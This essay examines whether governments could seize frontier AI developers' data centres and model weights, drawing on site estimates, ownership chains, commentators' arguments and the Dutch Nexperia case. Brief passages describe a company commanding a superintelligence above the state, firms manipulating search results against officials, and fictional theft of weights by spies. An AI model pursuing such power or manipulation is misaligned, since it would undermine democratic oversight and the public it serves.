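# Can a state seize an AI developer's data centres and model weights?

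## What there is to seize: buildings, chips, power and a file

A state seizes an AI developer when it takes physical control of the machines, buildings or storage that the developer depends on, under an order it can back with force. This mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Governments care about these models for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and the machines the models depend on are on some state's land, use its power grid and are within reach of its police. A government in a dispute with a developer therefore seems to have a last resort that no company can match.

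People disagree about how much that last resort is worth. Some think control of territory settles the matter. Others expect a seizure to succeed but to lose the state more than it gains, and others think a developer far enough ahead could escape one. China is the natural place to test these views, because its government has far more leverage over private firms than the US government has. A developer is a set of things in different places, often with different owners, and a state can hold some of them without getting any use from them. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the developer as a single object.

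### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Machines use the trained weights in a long series of calculations to produce an answer to a user's question. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable machines can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and even a very large file fits on a handful of storage drives.

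Compute means both the chips and machines that do calculations and the amount of calculation they supply. Training and inference both need it, but they can happen in different buildings. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, and has no current plan to train on them. A state that seized the finished site would interrupt DeepSeek's service without necessarily halting work on its next model. It would also have a copy of the weights on the premises, because machines need them to run a model.

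Caixin Global (2026) describes a rough geographic split in China, with training moving west, where energy is cheap, and inference moving east, closer to users. DeepSeek's plan doesn't fit this pattern, so a site's location is not a reliable guide to whether it is used for training or inference.

### What stands on the site

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings contain racks of chips, with network links fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one calculation. The site also has a substation, backup generators, cooling equipment and sometimes a private power plant outside the buildings. Fibre lines connect it to the internet and to the developer's other sites.

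A data centre of this kind is hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers concluded from satellite images that buildings on one Chinese campus were running, because the images showed water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosting where the fans were turning.

The rest of the developer's operation is much harder to see. The weights are stored in as many copies as the company has chosen to make. The access keys to that storage (passwords, cryptographic keys and permissions) may be in another city or country. The staff know how the code fits together, what went into the training data and what to do when a training run fails halfway through. Police can detain an engineer, but they can't confiscate the engineer's knowledge along with the servers.

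### How large a site is in 2026

A data centre's size is usually measured by its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware only, in megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to this figure. Epoch AI measures the amount of computing by converting every make of chip into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used American AI chip.

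OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is a good American example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts it at 824 MW of IT power across eight buildings. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW of electricity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Crusoe, which built the campus, disclosed a figure of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which makes about 400,000 chips for eight buildings. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates from the pace of construction that the last two are also running.

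The Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips are operating there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power now in use at 170 MW. The site has about a fifth of Abilene's power capacity but only about a thirteenth of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

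The table lists the two sites alongside three others, with figures from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | Owner of the chips | User | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (speculative) | ByteDance (speculative) | 221 | 123,000 |
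| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Probably various customers | 170 | 81,000 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | Alibaba (likely) | 169 | 32,000 |

These are outside estimates. Epoch AI says its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger's computing capacity. Errors of that size would not close the gap between the American and Chinese sites, but they could change the ranking among the Chinese sites.

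Even a very large site rarely holds all of a developer's compute. Abilene is the first of seven sites in Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, though in April 2026 it was the only one already running.

### Who owns which part

OpenAI owns little of what stands at Abilene. The campus land belongs to a company called Lancium, according to Crusoe (2026). Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre, and Crusoe (2024) named two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, as sponsors of the first two buildings. For the later phase, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) mentions construction loans arranged by JPMorgan Chase and 300 MW of on-site power generation. Crusoe leases the buildings to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to the data-centre directory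 Baxtel. The lease runs for 15 years, according to a press report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. OpenAI mainly has a contract for computing at Abilene, plus any copies of its weights that it keeps there.

An order addressed to OpenAI alone would therefore not deliver the chips, which belong to Oracle, or the buildings, which have their own landlords and lenders. Each of these parties could go to court or ask for compensation. But having so many parties involved also gives a government more of them to approach. If it only wants the computing to stop, it can go to the cloud company, the operator or the electricity supplier instead of the developer.

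Anthropic is in a similar position. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and a utility, Indiana Michigan Power, worked with Amazon to provide the high-voltage connection, DataCenterNews reports. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that Epoch AI lists as belonging to SpaceXAI, a rival developer.

Chinese arrangements vary just as much. Alibaba owns the chips at Zhangbei and probably uses them itself. VNET, a hosting company, operates the Ulanqab data centre. Its customers may place their own servers in its buildings and connect them to China's internet backbone. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the customer there, though Epoch AI marks that as speculative. VNET announced the project at a signing ceremony with the city government, so local officials were involved from the start.

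State telecom operators also rent out data centre space. Baxtel's *Huawei* entry for Horinger lists several data centres less than two miles away that belong to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, and Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* includes a 290 MW China Telecom project in Shanghai. Where a private developer rents space from a state carrier, the government does not need to seize the building, because a company it owns already holds it. That ownership does not give it the tenant's servers or keys.

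### Four words for taking over

People often use "nationalisation" for every kind of takeover, which blurs some differences that matter here.

Seizure means taking physical control of machines, buildings or storage by state order backed by force. It does not settle who owns them afterwards. Requisition is the compulsory temporary use of property by the state, normally with compensation and the property's return, as when a navy takes over merchant ships for the length of a war. Expropriation is the compulsory transfer of ownership to the state, and it can happen entirely on paper, with no immediate change in who physically controls the site. In state steering, the government directs a private firm without changing its ownership, through licences, procurement, the supply of compute and, in China, the channels of the Communist Party.

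The four can occur separately. Washington could requisition Oracle's chips at Abilene for six months, and OpenAI would still own its weights. Beijing could expropriate a developer's shares and find that the engineers had left. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that state steering is a better concept for China than nationalization, because Beijing has so many ways to shape a company's conduct that it has less need to take the company over.

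### Four things a state might want

A takeover, whatever its legal form, could serve several purposes. A government might want to stop the computing because it considers a model dangerous or a company disobedient. It might want to obtain the weights so that its own agencies can run the model, or to deny them to everyone else, including foreign governments and perhaps the developer. Or it might want to keep the model running and improving under new direction, which is presumably what officials mean when they call a developer a national asset.

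If the American government cut every source of electricity at Abilene, including the gas turbines and backup generators as well as the grid connection, computing at that site would stop. The government would not obtain the model weights, because any copies there would still be on drives inside the building, possibly encrypted. It would not deny the weights to anyone either, because OpenAI would still have any copies it had stored elsewhere. If the government wanted to keep the model running, cutting the power would work against that aim.

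If an employee gives officials a drive containing the weights and the decryption key, the state has obtained the model. The developer's data centres keep running as before, and the developer loses only its exclusive possession of the file.

The aims also differ in how much a state must control. To stop a site, it needs control of the power supply or the entrances. To obtain the weights, it needs one readable copy. To deny them to others, it must find every copy, including those it doesn't know exist. Keeping the model running requires chips, electricity, keys and people who know the system, and improving it requires people who are still willing to try. The Cairo Review's essay casts doubt on that last condition in particular, arguing that a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's compute.

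### The ladder from request to force

Calling seizure a last resort means that other steps come first. An official first asks a developer to do something, such as postpone a release or let government testers in. If the company declines, an agency can issue a formal order. If the company ignores the order, it faces a penalty, such as a fine, a lost licence, a cancelled contract or a halt to its supply of chips. The police go to the data centre, or the utility cuts its power, only after that.

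The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as "only the outer edge of a broader continuum", and expects the American and Chinese governments to use milder measures first. In the United States, it expects reporting duties and model tests, then conditions on training and release, then close integration with defence and intelligence work. It considers a takeover a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes. An American executive order of June 2026 is near the mild end of this range. It set up a voluntary channel through which developers can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. In China, the essay expects tighter licensing, a deeper party presence in the company, mandatory government access and control over compute before any expropriation, though China also has a mobilisation law that provides for requisition.

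These sequences are one analyst's forecasts. The same analyst reports that by mid-2026 neither country was close to formally taking over a leading developer, so nobody has seen a government complete a full sequence. A government might skip most of the steps in a war or after a disaster.

The possibility of force matters even when the state never uses it, because a company obeys an order partly out of concern for what would follow a refusal. A quiet request carries a good deal of weight if both sides believe that the state could get a working model by force. The company has more room to bargain if they expect a seizure to yield only a shut-down data centre and some encrypted drives, at least when the government wants to use the model rather than just get rid of it.

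## The view that whoever holds the territory can take the firm

Some writers think a developer threatened with force would have almost no room to bargain. Seth Herd (2024), who writes about AI safety, makes this case in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people. Herd was puzzled that discussions of such systems so often leave out government control. "Governments don't have to make AGI to control AGI," he writes, because they have a monopoly on force.

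Herd imagines "a couple of guys with guns showing up at the AGI company" and telling the managers that the government wants a say in every important decision. The staff carry on working, and the company keeps its servers and passwords. This is closer to the state steering the company under an open threat than to seizure. It makes the view harder to dismiss, because officials who leave the engineers in place don't have to decrypt a drive or work out how to restart a training run.

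Herd thinks a developer gains little by moving abroad, because it is "just changing which guys with guns will take over control". If a Chinese developer moved its people and machines to Singapore, it would escape Beijing's police but come within reach of Singapore's. That is enough to support Herd's conclusion that some government ends up in charge, but it wouldn't help Beijing much, especially if Beijing wanted to keep the model out of foreign hands.

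Countries without a frontier developer on their soil have the opposite worry. Ross Douthat's column in The Straits Times, *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), carries a warning that if whole economies come to depend on models that America makes and regulates, Washington will be able to switch those models off.

### Why a state would want to

Herd mostly argues that governments are able to take control. Two American writers, Ben Thompson and Noah Smith, focus on why a government would feel it had to. Both wrote in early March 2026, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

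Thompson's Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that a country with nuclear weapons is much harder for the United States to attack, and that if a private company developed such weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy that company. So if AI is going to matter as much as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military. In his view, either Anthropic leaves the final say over how its models are used to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

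He agrees with the democratic argument that elected leaders should make military decisions, but his own argument is separate and cruder: "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". It doesn't depend on elections, so it applies to China at least as well as to the United States.

Thompson concedes that current models are obviously not strong enough to rival the US military, but his conclusion depends on where the technology is heading. In June 2026 some people objected that Anthropic's latest model was too weak to justify a government order restricting access to it. Thompson (2026) answered in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the next model, or the one after that, would be strong enough.

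In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Smith builds on Thompson's article. He starts from the premise that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it. That is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon. A company that insists on full control of it is therefore asking for something no state grants. Smith expects any state, democratic or not, to try to seize control of frontier AI in some way once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

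Smith was partly answering Dean Ball, a policy writer who had described the government's threats against Anthropic as an attack on private property. He has some sympathy with that view. He calls Amodei a personal friend and dislikes the administration's methods, but he thinks the state's need for a monopoly on force comes before questions of law and property.

Both arguments give good reasons to expect an attempt, but they are weaker evidence that it would work or get the state what it wanted. Destroying Anthropic would remove a rival without giving the Pentagon a model it could use. Smith also describes a future in which the state has waited too long, and a company commands a superintelligence while the US government is just another "legacy organization" under the company's authority.

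### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems or helping a novice make a bioweapon, to shift opinion in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies would merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

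Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might join more or less voluntarily, and their relationship with the Defense Department might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. His reasons were practical. He doubted a start-up could keep its weights safe from Chinese spies, and he thought no chief executive should have sole command of what would be a military weapon.

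The idea soon had official backing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But as 2026 ends, OpenAI and Anthropic are still private, rival companies, and no government project has absorbed them. The defence-contractor part of the forecast looks more accurate so far. Thompson's March article quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had agreed to let the Defense Department use its models in classified settings. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. However, he pictured the state drawing the leading companies together, and in early 2026 the Pentagon was pushing one of them away.

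### How AI 2027 has China concentrate its labs

The most detailed account of a takeover in China is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario intended as a serious forecast. Its leading companies, "OpenBrain" in the United States and "DeepCent" in China, are invented.

In mid-2026 of the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, decides to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing existing projects. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres, with one campus training a new model while another supplies it with artificial data. Within about a year the best researchers have merged into a group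 led by DeepCent.

The state also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and guarded housing for the researchers. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go there. The zone holds 40 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity by February 2027 and more than half by August. Concentration also has a military purpose. The operators cut the site's outside connections, and the cyberattacks that the American president orders on DeepCent do no serious immediate damage.

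No company resists any of this, and the police never appear. The scenario therefore illustrates the territorial view but gives little reason to believe it. China also gains only modestly. In August 2027 DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips, and centralising the chips it has cannot fix that shortage.

The American government in *AI 2027* is more cautious. The president decides against nationalising OpenBrain after advisers warn that doing so would destroy what makes it valuable. Officials do prepare a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 20 to 50 per cent. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*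 that the group doesn't predict full nationalisation of AI companies. He expects governments to treat them more like uranium miners.

In reality, Chinese developers had not merged by late 2026, and the largest known data centres still had different owners. Forkast reports that DeepSeek, which has state-backed investors, is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, with a debut expected in the second quarter of 2027. State investment in a company preparing to sell shares to the public looks more like steering than expropriation. The scenario's writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought a later date more likely than not, so a missed year doesn't count heavily against them.

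### The argument as a list of premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but between them they rely on something like the following:

- A frontier developer's machines are large, fixed in place and visible.
- The machines need electricity and supplies from outside.
- The people who run them are within reach of the police.
- The state notices what the developer has built before the developer can resist.
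- Officials obey when their leaders order them to act.

If all five hold, the state can take control of the firm whenever it chooses. Most objections to the territorial view deny one of them.

The point about size and visibility holds for today's biggest sites, which outside analysts can find and measure from satellite images. It would not hold for a developer that could spread its computing over many small sites or move it to a country whose government would protect it. Proposals for scattered or foreign computing are attempts to avoid seizure in these ways.

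A reader commenting on Noahpinion gave the simplest version of the electricity premise, which is that the military could cut the power lines to Amodei's data centres if he tried to become a dictator. One objection is that a site may have its own gas turbines, but these still depend on fuel deliveries.

Police can easily reach engineers in San Francisco or Hangzhou. People who think a state would lose more than it gained from a seizure usually accept this and most of the argument's other premises. They dispute the value of what the state would seize, because they doubt that engineers under arrest or under orders would keep improving the model.

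The argument depends most on the state noticing in time, a premise that both Herd and Smith rely on. Herd thinks politicians may well miss what is happening until it is too late, but he can't believe that the whole national security establishment would. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has raised the objection that a firm far enough ahead could escape, which mainly challenges this premise. Aschenbrenner's historical examples support both sides. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning the American president about atomic bombs in 1939, but the full-scale effort to build one began only in December 1941. In the spring of 2020, Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. Governments do respond eventually, but a two-year delay could defeat the argument if a lead of a few months can decide a conflict, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might.

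Whether officials would obey an order to seize the firm gets the least attention. One reader of Herd's post suggested that technology companies could turn voters against hostile politicians by adjusting search results and news feeds, and could detect a planned takeover because officials' messages travel through their systems. Herd replied that this might apply to Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic control no media. His reply is a little weaker now that the Pentagon uses frontier models in classified work, though relying on a supplier is very different from taking its orders. Courts are another obstacle, because an official who would obey a lawful order might refuse one that a judge had blocked.

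The list also omits an assumption the conclusion needs, that whoever controls the machines and the people also controls the model. This may not hold if the drives are encrypted or copies are held elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model from its servers in under two hours. The US government keeps control of its territory throughout but fails to keep the model from its main rival.

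### Soft nationalisation and Herd's answer

Another group of researchers agrees that the US government will gain control over frontier AI, but doubts that it will take over the companies. Instead, they expect what they call soft nationalisation, with mild measures first and stronger ones later, as in the Cairo Review's essay. The measures they list include inspectors stationed inside companies, as at nuclear power plants, and government seats on company boards.

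These researchers think force could succeed, but that the government would still have good reasons not to use it. Some of the leading models belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, whose AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. Taking that work away would bring lawsuits and hurt millions of shareholders. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead. And the government mostly has specific aims, such as keeping the technology from China, which it can achieve without taking ownership. They don't rule out a full takeover, but they expect it only as a last resort.

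Herd later added a note to his post crediting this work with making his point in more detail. He agrees with the soft nationalisation researchers on a good deal, including that formal nationalisation is unlikely, but thinks they overestimate how hard the companies are to control. He expects governments to change or ignore laws when something seems important and urgent enough, and jokes that Congress would pass "the quickest bipartisan legislation ever". He suspects that existing security law is already sufficient, but admits that he is not a lawyer and that he put the question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot.

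Much of the disagreement is about how frightened officials are. If they see AI as a valuable industry with some security problems, they will worry a lot about lawsuits and share prices. If they think a company is about to acquire something like a private nuclear arsenal, Herd is probably right that they would quickly set those concerns aside. The Pentagon's move against Anthropic, which Thompson reads as going further than the law allowed, suggests that officials will overreach well before they are that frightened.

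The obstacles on the soft nationalisation list are also mostly American. The Chinese government has less to fear from shareholders' lawsuits and is not as committed to keeping the state out of business, so even if these obstacles protect OpenAI, they protect DeepSeek much less.

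## The view that seizure is possible but costs more than it gains

In The Cairo Review's essay on nationalising AI labs, Paul Triolo accepts that the Chinese government can take over any AI developer on its territory, but thinks it would be a mistake. He spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, and now leads technology policy at the consultancy DGA ASG. According to The Cairo Review's profile *Paul Triolo*, several of his clients there are AI companies. They presumably prefer being steered by the state to being seized, so he isn't a disinterested observer, but his argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

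Triolo calls the belief that Beijing could nationalise its leading labs overnight "partly true and mostly misleading", because a government with so much power over private companies can usually get what it wants without a takeover.

### What Beijing can do without taking anything

Chinese developers have to file and register their models, so regulators can delay a release. Cybersecurity reviews and data rules give officials grounds to inspect a company or limit what it does with data. State agencies and state-owned companies are large customers and can take their business elsewhere. Officials also influence how much compute a company gets, and they can pass on instructions informally through the party. If Triolo is right, officials will seldom need to take a company outright, whether or not Chinese law allows it.

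A takeover, however, could damage what makes the company useful. The loss of researchers discussed in the essay is only part of the risk. Chinese labs also compete hard with one another, change their products quickly, sell to commercial customers and work with developers abroad, all of which a takeover could disrupt. Managers who answered mainly to a ministry would have less reason to try an unusual model design that might fail. Triolo thinks Beijing knows this, because its policy documents repeatedly mention attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

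This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A government can praise private business in general and still seize one company. China has never nationalised a frontier developer, so nobody knows how many researchers would leave or work less hard if it did.

Some of the damage from a seizure would occur abroad. Triolo argues that when the United States restricts access to American models, foreign governments and businesses become more interested in Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Part of the attraction is that no government can suddenly withdraw them. If the Chinese government seized the company that makes them, foreign users would keep the versions they had downloaded but would have good reason to worry about future ones. American analysts already tend to see Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. A formal takeover would seem to confirm that view and would probably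 strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip controls.

Steering can also harm a developer. Triolo thinks the main risk in China is that the state gradually adds so many controls that it drives away talent and discourages experiments. A company forced to take on partners and report constantly could lose the same researchers as a nationalised one, only more slowly. So the argument shows that seizure is worse than moderate steering, but not that it is worse than every kind of steering.

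### Computing capacity the state already owns

A government might seize a developer's machines to run a model on them. Beijing has less need to do this than most governments because it has paid for a large amount of computing capacity. w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), drawing on Reuters reporting, puts state investment in computing data centres at 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2024, about ten times the 2023 figure. The industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025.

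Many of these centres had too few customers, so the ministry began working with the three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, on a network to connect the centres and sell their spare capacity. A customer would state how much computing it needed, and a central cloud service would find the machines. Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank attached to the ministry, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. His slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing capacity nationwide.

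A network like this would let officials run a model on state companies' machines, if they had a readable copy of its weights or the developer had already published them. Officials could also use the schedule to reward or punish developers, by giving one company cheap capacity and moving another down the queue. In an emergency, the network's operators could reassign machines without sending anyone to a private data centre.

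These benefits depend on the network working well, which is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes many of the centres as idle or running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Some use Nvidia chips and others Huawei's, which rely on different software, so programs written for one often need changes to run on the other. Many western sites also missed the government's target of a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds, which matters for services that must respond immediately.

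The spending is also modest by frontier standards: the 2024 total is less than a quarter of the $15 billion development at Abilene, and it was spread over many sites. The spare capacity might be good enough to answer officials' questions with a finished model, but it would be much less useful for training a new frontier model, which requires many similar chips with fast connections between them. To keep a leading model improving, Beijing would still depend on companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, which own the better clusters.

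### What would push Beijing further

Triolo doesn't rule out a takeover. He gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One lab or model becomes strategically indispensable, and the company resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social uses.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, large-scale unrest or a flow of political information that regulators can't control.
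- A war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute and capable models.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over compute, because leading labs rely on offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

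Even then, he expects officials to begin by strengthening the measures they already use. They would probably tighten licences and control over compute, require partnerships with state-owned companies or national laboratories, restrict overseas access to the models, and give managers direct instructions. They would formally expropriate a company only if all this failed, or if the company had become both central and unmanageable.

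The condition about resisting guidance seems far from being met. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies already use frontier models for such work. Chinese labs have therefore had fewer occasions than Anthropic to refuse a military request.

Triolo's list for the United States is similar. Washington might go further if a model reached a widely recognised danger threshold, if the military came to depend on frontier models, if China made a breakthrough, or if regulators learned too late about a major training run. Beijing worries less about being caught by surprise because it supervises companies more closely. The American government has weaker tools for steering companies day to day, and Triolo thinks the risk there is that officials will do too little until a crisis and then improvise. Beijing would therefore find seizure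 easier but has less reason to attempt it.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The closest recent test of the claim that seizure costs more than it gains comes from the chip industry. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

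On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business (Dutch government, 2025, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the order as a one-year freeze on changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff.

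Karremans acted because he believed that Nexperia's chief executive, who also controls Wingtech, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. The order came a day after the United States extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Bloomberg Law, *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law*, 2025), and Dutch officials had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from that rule. But Karremans told parliament that he had not acted on instructions from any other country (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

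The state took no factories, machines or shares, so its intervention was closer to directing the company by legal order than to seizing it. In a second letter, the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* of 19 November 2025, Karremans rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken control of Nexperia. He described the state's role as that of a supervisor and wrote that normal production and exports could, and had to, continue.

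Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through a separate court case. On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to investigate how the business was being run. The court suspended the chief executive, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government denied any responsibility for those decisions, though it had joined the case to explain its own order.

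Most of what happened next followed from how Nexperia makes its chips. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce most of the silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of its Chinese unit in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

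On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch public heard about the order, Beijing imposed an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites. The sites then needed licences to supply customers, and getting them was slow and uncertain. The Associated Press (2025) reported that carmakers in several countries ran low on chips and that Honda had to shut down a factory in Mexico. Supplies began to recover after the United States and China announced an agreement on 1 November. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". eNCA's *Netherlands halts Nexperia takeover in gesture to China* notes that he can reinstate it. Nexperia still has to tell him when it moves equipment or knowledge between sites.

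### Where Nexperia stands now

Even after the order was suspended, the court's measures stayed in force and Nexperia's Chinese operations remained split from the rest of the company. By February 2026 the court had concluded that the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

Nexperia has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer controls them. This led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Revenue fell by only about 1 per cent that year, to $2.04 billion, and the company would have made an operating profit of about $414 million without the one-off items. Wingtech has done much worse, with revenue down 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and its shares down more than 70 per cent this year.

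Both halves of Nexperia have found ways to manage without each other. The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. The Chinese unit lost its supply of European wafers. Its top executive said at a product launch in Shanghai that it had reached mass production with 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state newspaper China Daily.

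The legal dispute between Nexperia and Wingtech is growing. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over an alleged rival supply chain. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and control of Nexperia back. A court in Dongguan has frozen some of Nexperia's assets on Wingtech's behalf. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's reply that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

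The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors whether they would buy a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech claims the officials proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese businesses while outsiders took control of the rest, and calls this "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone or preparing to divide the company. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the company could reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

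### How far the comparison goes

The Nexperia case gives important but partial support to the claim about the harm seizure would do. The Dutch government only ordered supervision of the company, a fairly mild power. It took no property and told the factories to carry on as normal, but carmakers still ran short of chips within weeks. An armed seizure of a similar company could easily cause more disruption. The case also suggests that steering a company can be disruptive, which weakens the argument that it is the safe alternative to seizure.

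An AI developer can be divided between countries in much the same way. It may train a model in one country, serve customers from another and buy chips from a third, so a government that takes the part within its reach may be unable to use it without the rest. Such a split can also be hard to reverse. Karremans suspended his order on Nexperia after seven weeks, but the company is still divided more than a year later.

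However, the case also gives some support to the view that territory is enough. Court orders in Amsterdam did not give Nexperia control of the plant in Dongguan. The managers of the Chinese operations were in China and sided with Wingtech, and a Chinese court backed them. The Chinese unit then kept its factories running and found new wafers. A government that took over an AI developer whose managers cooperated might likewise be able to keep it running and replace lost supplies.

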